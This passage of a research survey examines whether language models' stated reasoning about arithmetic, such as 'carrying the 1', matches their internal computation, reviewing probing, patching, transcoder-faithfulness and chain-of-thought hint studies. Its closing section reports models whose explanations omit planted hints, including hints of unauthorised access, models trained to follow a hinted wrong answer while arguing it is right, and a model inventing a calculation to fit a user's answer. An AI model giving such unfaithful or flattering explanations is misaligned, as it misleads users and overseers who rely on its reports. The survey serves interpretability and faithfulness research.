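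Wen and colleagues found that errors cluster where the potential is close to a whole number, as expected if the estimate contains random noise. They put the standard deviation of the noise at about 0.05. With that much noise, a model would wrongly add a carry about a third of the time when the potential is 0.98, and almost never make a mistake when it is 1.5. The 0.05 figure comes from Qwen on a harder task, so it can't be used to predict error rates for Gemma or Mistral, but it shows how a model could use distant digits and still make mistakes when a column adds up to 9.

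The evidence that Qwen calculates a carry as a separate step is weaker. A probe read the carry from the last layer with 96.84% accuracy, but other probes could read the column total and the model's answer there. The carry follows from these two, so the first probe may be computing it from them. The researchers also changed the model's answer by pushing its activations from those typical of "4 with a carry of 1" towards those typical of "5 with a carry of 2". This also moves the activations towards the answer 5, so the change in the output doesn't show that the carry caused it.

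A correction experiment provides better evidence that the errors arise in the carries. Wen and colleagues combined a probe's reading of the column total with a value for the carry, and used the result to replace suspicious digits. In one comparison, 86.7% of digits were correct when a probe supplied the carry, and 96.0% were correct when the researchers supplied the true one. But they write that they haven't located the circuit that does the arithmetic.

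### Networks that carry by design of their training

Some small transformers trained only on addition implement a carry algorithm. According to Wen and colleagues' summary of work by Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez, these networks sort their inputs into types of sum. Three types are enough for adding two numbers. A column whose digits add up to 8 or less never produces a carry, one that adds up to 10 or more always does, and one that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. A network that tracks these types can add correctly however far a carry has to travel, provided it has enough layers to follow it.

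For 36 + 59, such a network would classify 6 + 9 as a column that produces a carry, and so change the 8 from 3 + 5 to a 9. It has learned no English, so it can't explain how it adds. But "it carried the 1" would be a true description of what it did, although the same words were false when Claude wrote them.

The difference may come from training. A network trained only on long sums has to handle chains of carries to get them right. A language model is trained on ordinary text, where numbers are mostly short and a size estimate and a last digit are usually enough to add them. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

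### How specific a claim must be

"I added 36 and 59" is true on all of these accounts, so they give no grounds to reject it. But "I carried the 1" is specific enough to test by intervention, as the patching experiments in Llama and Gemma show, and so is a model's claim that it counted forward from August to February. If Llama made that claim, the 14 that appears when researchers patch its activations into a sum would be evidence against it.

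A claim can also be too detailed for existing experiments to check. If a model said it had rotated 36 and 59 around a circle, the experiments could support the claim that it used a circle, but they haven't isolated the rotation. They also couldn't show that a model was wrong to say it had used a parity rule instead of a circle with period 2, because the same neurons fit both descriptions.

Evidence about whether a model's explanation is true has to come from that model, working on the same kind of problem. Llama and Gemma gave different results on the same pairs of sums, so finding no carry in one is a poor reason to call the other's explanation false. The refutation of Claude's claim still depends on Claude's own graph and the interventions that tested it. The other studies make Claude's two-path method more believable, because open models also combine information about size and remainders,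 but they show that a model could have carried.

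## Whether Olmo 3 uses the carries it writes down

After it had answered, Claude said that it had carried the 1. If a model writes the same words in a chain of thought, they could be true even if it never carries when it adds without written working. But for such a model, they are true only if the later digits depend on the written carry.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested this on Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers also publish its training data and intermediate versions. It compares three successive versions, or checkpoints, of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The first was trained to imitate example answers. The middle one was also trained on comparisons of better and worse answers, and the final one was also trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers.

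### How much the working helps

Dalton gave each checkpoint 128 sums at each of three lengths: two, four and six digits. One prompt asked for only the answer, and another asked the model to solve the sum step by step. Some responses hit the length limit before they finished, so the comparison covers only sums for which a checkpoint completed both:

| Checkpoint | Sums compared | Correct, answer only | Correct, with working | Change (points) |
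|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% | +5.0 |
| Middle | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% | −2.6 |
| Final | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% | +6.2 |

Only the final checkpoint's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.034 after correction for three tests), but this doesn't show that the later training made working more useful. On the 290 sums that both the first and final checkpoints completed with and without working, working added 2.4 points for the first and 6.2 for the final. The 3.8-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 9.7). The comparison also leaves out many of the sums where working might matter most, because the final checkpoint completed both responses for only 63 of the 128 six-digit sums.

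The final checkpoint got most sums right without any working. It may have memorized some of the two-digit sums, since 76 of the 98 distinct ones appeared in the public data for these training stages. But only one of the four-digit sums (9999 + 1) and none of the six-digit sums appeared there. The model must therefore have some way of adding internally, and it might write carries without using them.

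### Reading a carry and swapping it

Dalton trained probes on the first and final checkpoints to read the carry into and out of each column. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any working, the probes identified the incoming carry correctly 71.1% of the time in the first checkpoint and 73.8% in the final one, averaged over all layers. Always guessing the more common value would have scored 57.3%. Two-thirds of the way through the working, the probes' accuracy had fallen to 57.2% and 60.8%.

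So the probes could read the carries about equally well in the two checkpoints, but not very well in either. They had to learn patterns in 4,096 numbers from at most 192 training sums, so more data might have improved them. The model may also have been working on a different column at the point where the probes were applied.

To test whether the model uses an internal carry, Dalton tried to change it. In one invented example, 2347 + 1425 = 3772, the ones add up to 12, so the tens are 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. In another, 5131 + 2611 = 7742, the ones digit of the answer is also 2, but the ones produce no carry. Swapping only the carry from the second sum into the first should make the tens 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 and the answer 3762. The hundreds and thousands should stay the same, because the tens column produces no carry in either case. Any other new answer would count as a failure.

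The first method pushed activations along the direction the probe used to tell a carry from no carry. This favoured the predicted answer no more than equally large pushes in random directions did.

The second was a learned swap. An algorithm trained on 1,024 pairs of sums searched for the part of the activations that would have the right effect when exchanged. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the first checkpoint and eight (12.5%) in the final one. It was also not very precise, since it exchanged about half of the 4,096 numbers at the chosen point. In the first checkpoint, it left the other digits intact only 62.5% of the time.

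Finally, Dalton patched in all the activations at layer 27 of 32 for the eight tokens just before the column's calculation. This produced the predicted answer in none of 64 pairs.

These failures resemble Baeumel and colleagues' result for Llama 3 8B, where interventions changed single digits but mostly did not pass on a carry. Olmo may still have an internal carry. Dalton notes that it may be spread over many tokens or layers, or stored in a form these methods can't isolate.

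The text may also have undermined the learned swap, because the working in that experiment stated each carry twice, at the end of one column's line and again just before the next column. If the activations are changed at only one of these points, the model can still read the carry from the other. Patching did transfer a carry in Gemma 2 9B, so this kind of intervention can work in the right place.

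### Readable numbers that the answer doesn't use

A probe can read a number accurately from a place where the network makes no use of it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The position D counts from 0 at the right, and the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The number 100 in base 8 is 144. For the middle digit, D is 1, so the formula divides 100 by 8, rounds 12.5 down to 12, and takes the remainder after dividing by 8, which is 4. The networks got 99.83% of new problems right. At the token for D, probes could read both $B^D$ and the quotient $N/B^D$, with $R^2$ values of 1.00 and 0.96 (where 1 is perfect). These results are consistent with the networks following the formula and passing the quotient on from there, but they don't prove that the networks did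 so.

To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions received from that token with what they would have received in another problem. If the token passed on the quotient, changing N from 100 to 200 should have made the quotient 25 and the answer 1. The answer never changed when the other problem had a different N or B, but it switched to the other problem's answer in 99.84% of cases when D was different. So the token was passing on the digit position, not the quotient. Some of the intermediate numbers were almost as readable before training, when the networks had not yet learned any method. The networks may still calculate a quotient at the output positions, which the study doesn't fully analyse.

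*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a full-sized language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to name the capital of the country where a given city is located. From layer 12 on, the country was readable at the last token with 92% to 100% accuracy, but up to layer 20, replacing all the activations there had no effect on the answer. The model instead used the country information at the city's token.

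Probes can also miss information that is present. In four models, Merin tried to read one of the question's digits at the last token of the prompt. Ordinary probes trained on a small set of problems were right only 12% to 27% of the time, but comparing prompts that differed only in that digit showed that the information was there. The low scores midway through Olmo's working are therefore poor evidence that the carry is absent.

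A swap can produce the expected answer even if it doesn't transfer the carry. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. One of their pairs is 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. Removing the carry from the first sum should give 82, but so would copying the tens digit, 8, from the second. The swap seemed to work in the middle layers on pairs like this.

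Other pairs can distinguish between the two explanations. If the carry from 30 + 47 = 77 replaces the one in 17 + 25 = 42, the answer should be 32, but copying the tens digit would give 72. On randomly chosen pairs, where the carry and the tens digit are independent, the method failed completely. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the apparent carry was probably the tens digit of the answer. They suggest that the model may have no separate carry, or may store it in a form their methods couldn't find.

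### Hiding the written carries

A readable carry, then, is not evidence that Olmo carries, and a failed swap is not evidence that it doesn't. Dalton's experiments on the written working are more informative. The first of these kept the text fixed but blocked all later attention to one step at a time, such as a sentence or a bullet point. The measure of a step's importance was how much this changed the model's predictions for later tokens:

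$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of token $x$ with the step visible, and $q(x)$ is its probability with the step hidden. Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 6 a probability of 0.1, and hiding the carry changes both to 0.5. The change is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A step's importance is its largest average effect on any one later step or on the answer.

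Steps that applied a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", were more important in the middle and final checkpoints than in the first. Formatting and repetitions of the question mattered little in all three. In subtraction, the checkpoints differed less in how much they relied on written borrows.

A high score shows only that a step influenced the predictions. The middle checkpoint had high scores for carries, yet writing out its working did not improve its accuracy. Hiding a step didn't make the original answer less likely on average.

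Dalton then let each checkpoint continue a partial solution written by the final one. Hiding only the step that applied a carry did little more damage than hiding a random step. The step before it often states the same carry, so the next test hid both steps. In the final checkpoint, this changed the digit in question significantly more often than hiding a random pair of steps. Fewer answers were completely correct in all three:

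| Checkpoint | Nothing hidden | Random pair hidden | Both carry steps hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| Middle | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

This is good evidence that the continuation depends on the text around a carry, but weaker evidence that the carry itself matters, because hiding these steps also changed other digits and made some responses less likely to finish. It also doesn't suggest that dependence grew with training. The first checkpoint dropped 32 points more when the carry steps were hidden than when a random pair was, and the final checkpoint dropped 25 points more. The sample is small too. Dalton reports 51 sums, but the percentages in the table all fit whole numbers out of 28.

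More than half of the answers were still correct when both steps were hidden. The model may have recomputed the missing carry from the digits in the question, which it could still use.

### Exchanging the working

Dalton also gave checkpoints each other's working, cut off just before the final answer. On 100 sums of two or four digits, the first checkpoint got 89% right with its own working and 96% with the final checkpoint's. The final checkpoint got 95% right with its own working and 91% with the first checkpoint's. Later training seems to have improved the model's written working more than its ability to use it.

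Yet the two checkpoints got 99% and 98% of these sums right without any working. On ten of them, both checkpoints were right without working, but the first had written working that led to a wrong answer. When Dalton gave both checkpoints this faulty working, the first repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final one seven times.

The working therefore affects the answer, sometimes for the worse. But a model could get the same wrong answer by copying a total from the last line without using any of the carries. Dalton acknowledges that the models might be calculating from the text, checking against it or extracting an answer from it. A more direct test would change a single written carry from 1 to 0, remove everything after it, and see whether the next digit the model writes falls by one.

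Dalton also interrupted the working at various points and asked for the answer. The models often answered correctly at the start, became much less accurate once the working had begun, and recovered near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of cases in any comparison had reached a correct answer that stayed correct at every later point. This fits with the final answer building on the working. However, an interrupted solution often ends with a partial result, and the model may give that instead of an answer it could otherwise have produced.

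### When the answer appears

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer evidence that models use the arithmetic they write down, though on simpler problems, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" The prompt included three worked examples, so the model wrote out B = 5 and then A = 1 + 5 before answering 6.

Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its solution, probes could read B with at most 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. While it was writing, accuracy reached 100% for B and 97.4% for A. In all nine models tested on this type of problem, the probes did not pass the researchers' 90% accuracy threshold for either value until the model was writing its solution.

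Kudo and colleagues then replaced some of the model's activations with those from a different problem. Replacing the activations for the written steps often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while replacing the activations for the question had little effect. The influence came mainly from the latest step that contained the value the model needed. They conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the model's computation, at least in this controlled setting.

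That setting has no carries, because every value is a single digit. The study also tests only whether the answer depends on the working, not whether the working depends on something fixed before the model began. The omission matters because in Claude's cosine example, the 0.8 in the working came from the user's suggested answer.

Merin tested the claim again in Qwen2.5-7B, first with no written working. Changing the activations at all five positions between B's equation and the token just before the answer gave the result expected from a different B in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, compared with 88% to 90% for changing a digit's own token in the question. The model therefore doesn't seem to calculate B early and carry it forward on its own, which agrees with Kudo and colleagues. When the model wrote out its working, Merin's tests could not determine whether it held B before it started writing.

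## How far tracing tools match the models they describe

The case against Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 depends on a graph of the replacement model, in which a transcoder replaces Claude's MLP layers. If Claude did carry the 1 but the transcoder reached 95 another way, the graph would make a true explanation look false. The graph is evidence against Claude's explanation only if the replacement model is mechanistically faithful, meaning it takes the same steps as Claude.

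Nobody has an independent record of how Claude adds, so researchers have studied this problem in tiny networks whose method they already know.

### A shortcut from repeated data

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that turns every number in a list into its absolute value, so that −0.4 becomes 0.4. It needs two neurons for each number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

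ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. A transcoder trained on random lists learned this same solution.

Olah then repeated one list, [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], throughout the training data. Even when this list made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises it and produces the whole answer at once. The original network has no such step because it processes each number separately.

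For example, suppose the extra feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result to each of the first three outputs. For the repeated list, it writes 3 − 2 = 1 to each, which is correct. If the third number changes to 0.7, the feature writes 0.7 to all three, while the real network would give 1, 1 and 0.7. Anyone who studied the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network's first output depends on the third number.

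The transcoder learns the shortcut because training penalises it for using many features at once, and using one feature for the whole list incurs a smaller penalty than using three. The shortcut arises only with both this penalty and the repetition.

Sums like 6 + 9 = 15 are common in ordinary text, so a transcoder could learn separate entries for them even if Claude worked out last digits by a more general rule. Part of the "memorised addition table" might therefore be in the transcoder and not in Claude. The transcoder could also have hidden a carry if it had memorised 36 + 59 as a whole, but it probably didn't memorise that sum, because the "_6 + _9" feature is active for many pairs of numbers, as well as in tables and citations.

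Olah argues that a transcoder's computation can't differ much from the model's, since the transcoder has to reproduce the model's activations after every layer. Similarly, if two sorting programs must hold the same items in memory after every step, they are probably using the same algorithm. But the absolute-value example shows that a transcoder and a model can still compute differently within a layer.

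One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the repeated list and the invented feature above, the first three rows and columns would be:

$$\text{network: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{extra feature: } \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

When Olah penalised such differences, the extra feature disappeared, but some of the remaining features were still slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in real models, whose neurons often help to represent several things.

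### Two steps drawn as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an error that is closer to a missing carry. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand. It outputs "true" if exactly one of a and b is true *and* exactly one of c and d is true. With 1 for true and −1 for false, its first layer calculates

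$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and its second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If a is true and b is false, then e is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If a and b are the same, e and f are both 0. So the final value i is 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Four features in the first layer responded to the four inputs with the answer "true" and produced both the intermediate values and the final answer. A graph of this transcoder would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, but in the real network the answer depends on the intermediate values, and cutting the link between the layers destroys it. Transcoders trained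 to reproduce one layer each did find the second step.

The training penalty encourages this. As Ameisen and colleagues define it, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes to later layers. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers has a combined length of

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2+1^2} = 2$$

whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total of 4. (The actual penalty also flattens out for large values.) Once an early feature is active, it can therefore write a later result more cheaply than a new feature can compute it.

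The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the intermediate values, but its final answer didn't depend on them, which weakens Olah's argument about copying every layer. Suppose Claude worked out the carry from 6 + 9 in one layer and added it to 3 + 5 in a later one. An early transcoder feature could write the final tens digit directly, and the graph would then show no carry.

Claude's graph is less suspicious than this in two ways. It has several steps, from the numbers to the lookup features and then to features of the sum. The researchers also intervened on Claude itself, so any step the transcoder skipped would still have run, at least in the layers after the intervention. When they suppressed "_6", the size estimate stayed mostly intact. If the estimate depended on a carry from the last digits, it should have changed, unless the 9 counted twice and still produced a carry. Swapping in "_4 +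 _1", which produces no carry, would remove this doubt.

The Boolean network has only 16 possible inputs, so a transcoder can easily memorise them all. The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may be impractical in a real language model, but they found signs of the same tendency in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. There, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Transcoders for single layers didn't show this imbalance.

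The researchers also compared the two kinds of transcoder on a passage from a standard software licence, in which the model Gemma 2 2B has to predict the word "sell". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, while the single-layer graph included general features for lists of verbs. Suppressing those features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The model therefore seems to have a general mechanism that the cross-layer graph doesn't show, but the researchers can't be certain which graph is right. It would be useful to check the addition graph by drawing it with both kinds of transcoder.

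When the researchers discussed the work online, one reader objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on numbers other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers replied that two different methods can agree on every input, as repeated addition and school multiplication do. The reply is more convincing for this report's question, because carrying and estimating can also agree on every sum.

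Another reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the penalty makes such omissions systematic. But a reader who had trained transcoders for Qwen 3 with the penalty modified to apply to each layer separately saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers, so the penalty may be only part of the explanation.

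### How well the transcoder fits

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, averaged over the layers, which means that it failed to reproduce roughly a fifth of the variation in the MLP outputs. For the 18-layer research model, the error was about 11.5%. These averages don't show which information is missing. A carry could easily be part of what the transcoder misses, because it is a single yes-or-no fact.

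Without the corrections that force it to match the original, the 18-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of the test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so this was a fairly hard test.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and how much consists of error nodes, which represent the corrections. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or the prompt, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the output. *Replacement* is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node.

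One example graph of the 18-layer model had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Replacement is lower because gaps compound along a path. If features explain 80% of the input at each of two steps, only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the influence can be traced from start to finish. Both scores come from a single graph of a smaller model, so they can't be used to judge how complete the graph of 36 + 59 is.

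Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs against the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured change was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features matter most to which others. Some of this agreement is probably to be expected, though, because an intervention almost automatically confirms a direct edge.

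The replacement model matches the original less closely as effects pass through more layers. The researchers disturbed both models in the same way and compared the changes that followed. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers, the directions drifted apart and the sizes became badly wrong. Larger transcoders were, if anything, slightly worse. This matters for carrying because a carry would have to affect the answer through several layers, and the replacement model is least reliable over that span.

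Lindsey and colleagues judged that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. This figure doesn't measure how often the graphs were correct.

Rewording a prompt can also change which features appear. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for rewordings that changed the 20 strongest features at each layer. For a Gemma 2 2B transcoder, replacing one word with a synonym left an average overlap equivalent to about 14 or 15 of the 20, and rephrasing the whole sentence left nine or ten. Some of the lost overlap may reflect real changes in the model, since 21% of the synonym replacements changed GPT-2's own prediction. The addition result looks less sensitive to wording, because the same set of features appeared with the "calc:" prompt and in conversation.

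### What the graphs leave out

Because the graphs freeze attention, they sometimes omit the main thing to explain. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The original graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. How strongly one position attends to another depends on the activations at both. If researchers break these activations into features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

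$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, w_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of a feature at the position that is reading, $b_j$ is the activation of a feature at the position it might read from, and $w_{ij}$ is how much the pair raises or lowers the score. In the "Aunt Sally" text, features for names of aunts and uncles at the two positions drew attention to "Sally". When the researchers suppressed these features at the earlier position, Claude predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

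Kamath and colleagues also asked Claude whether 18 + 5 = 23. It said yes, and it said no when they changed the 5 to a 6. They found no clear sign that it first worked out the sum and then compared it with 23. Instead, features at "23" for numbers separated by 5 interacted with features for the second number. If Claude said it had checked by adding 18 and 5, this finding would count against its account, but not decisively. They describe interventions that could turn a yes into a no for a similar question about whether bananas are yellow, but for the sum they describe only what they observed.

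The new method uses features of the residual stream instead of a transcoder, so the edges that pass through MLP layers are no longer simple multiplications and may be valid only very close to the original prompt. It also doesn't automatically show why the model ignored other tokens.

The graphs also normally omit inactive features. Suppose that Claude had a "no carry" feature that was on by default and pushed the answer to 36 + 59 towards 85, and that the 6 and 9 switched it off. The graph wouldn't show this part of the carry, because the feature would be inactive. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts to find such features. For addition, researchers could compare 36 + 59 with 36 + 52, which needs no carry, and look for features that are active in only one of them.

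Error nodes affect later nodes but have no inputs, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one request for malware written with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see that Claude refused, but couldn't trace the refusal back to those words.

Features may also be more specific than the ideas researchers look for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completed with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. A carry could be split in the same way. There are 25 pairs of digits that add up to 10 or more, and the lookup features for these pairs could each raise the tens digit without any feature that a person would label "carry". In the published graph, "_6 + _9" feeds features for the last digit, which is evidence against the carry being split this way.

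Human choices affect the tests as well as the labels. The researchers usually intervened on whole groups of features, tried several layers, and kept the one with the largest effect. This makes it easier to confirm that a group matters than to measure how much. They also chose not to measure whether their simplified diagrams were sufficient to produce the answer, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

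Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even a large weight between two features can be misleading, because the features may never interact on real text. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this problem in their map of the addition features by leaving out features that were rarely active on sums.

### Tests on mechanisms that are already known

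Some interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. They recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative.

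The obvious alternative to the addition method shown in Claude's graph is carrying. Researchers could train a cross-layer transcoder on one of the small addition networks that do carry and see whether the carry appears in that network's graph. If it didn't, the absence of a carry from Claude's graph would be much weaker evidence that Claude doesn't carry.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a test of this kind on GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier research had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

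Goodfire's transcoder, trained without information about this task, also produced features that promote larger numbers, but the match was only partial. The most influential feature for one of the predicted years promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting date, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, and one promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

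Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, so combining many prompts might have given a cleaner result. Still, some of the features looked more like entries in a table than the original neurons did, which is another reason to be cautious about Claude's lookup features. The transcoder captured the general behavior, but whether a model carried a digit is a finer distinction than whether it favors later years.

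Standard scores don't always identify the better description either. Researchers usually score a circuit made of a model's own components by replacing the signals outside it, for example with signals from another prompt, and checking how closely the output still matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these scores with how well the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts.

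The researchers compared circuits of equal size that four automatic methods had found for four tasks. Depending on the method, the standard score ranked the circuit with the worse behaviour higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. In a separate experiment on the task with years, using circuits the researchers had made by editing a known one, the error rate was 4.4% when they replaced signals with those from other prompts and 53.4% when they set the signals to zero.

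A circuit can do well in this test because it works well with the artificial signals around it, even if it describes the normal model poorly. Geng and colleagues restored some of the normal signals in 100 selected cases where the worse circuit had ranked higher, and the better circuit then ranked higher in 96 of them.

These circuits aren't transcoder graphs, so the percentages don't apply to Claude's addition. But the interventions on Claude also created unusual conditions, because the researchers had to push features to negative values.

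### Tracing the model's own neurons

Researchers could avoid the risk of a misleading transcoder by tracing the neurons themselves. They moved away from neurons partly because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that this is less of a problem if one looks at what a neuron adds to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promotes "John".

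In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

This weakens one of the main reasons for using a replacement model. It also supports the method Arora and colleagues used on Llama, which traces the model's own neurons instead of an imitation that could take different steps. Shabalin and Piotrowski provide further support using the Jacobian, the measure from Olah's example. In late layers of Gemma 3 models, transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than neurons at matching the MLP's Jacobian, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

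In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can study networks directly, without first training another model to untangle them. Ameisen and colleagues had found in 2025 that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on their measures of interpretability and graph quality, but the transcoders' advantage may depend on how researchers interpret the neurons.

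A complete graph of a large model could also be very hard to read because of the number of neurons involved. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how many neurons a model needs by keeping only the most active ones at each token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied this test to 23 open models. Within each family of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep their predictions almost unchanged. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

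Tracing 36 + 59 through Claude's own neurons would give an independent check on the missing carry, but it wouldn't explain attention, reveal which inactive units matter or remove the need to interpret what each unit does. Only Anthropic has the access to do this. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully decomposing models into understandable parts, but now concentrates more on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

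## Explanations that leave out a planted hint

Researchers don't know beforehand how a large model adds, so they can't be sure that a traced circuit is right. They know more about the cause of an answer when they plant a hint in the question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and they can check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the answer to every worked example in the prompt was A. The models then chose A more often on a new question, but their chains of thought gave other reasons.

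In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system and gave it the answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

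Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. They often argued that the wrong answer was right, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku made up a cosine to fit the user's answer. However, Anthropic points out that these questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought. On harder tasks, it might be more difficult for a model to leave out its real reasons.

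### When an omission makes an explanation false

An explanation that leaves out a hint may contain no false statement, unlike Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, which described a carry that the traced calculation didn't contain. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful, even though no short text can list everything that influenced an answer.

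Zaman and Srivastava tested this on three small open models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention it. They then sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, that chance was close to 90%. They take the increase as a sign that many of the original explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

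This argument is weaker than it looks, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts whenever a model mentions the hint at all. If each explanation had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance for 16 would be

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

Someone who reads a single explanation would still miss the hint nine times out of ten. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was metadata or black squares beside an option.

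Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through the chain of thought without appearing in it. The hint changes the reasons the model writes, and those reasons then affect its answer, but the reader doesn't learn why the model wrote them.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as mentioning a hint. Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 chains of thought from 12 open models in three ways. A keyword search found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint, a keyword search combined with a language model found 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 on its own found 69.7%. The scoring method alone can change the result by about 13 percentage points, so small differences between studies mean little.

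### A false expert opinion

Even a perfect count of hint mentions would not show what happens inside the model. When an explanation omits a hint, the model may have ignored the hint while writing the explanation, or used the hint without naming it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, looked for evidence of this unstated use in the activations of four small open models.

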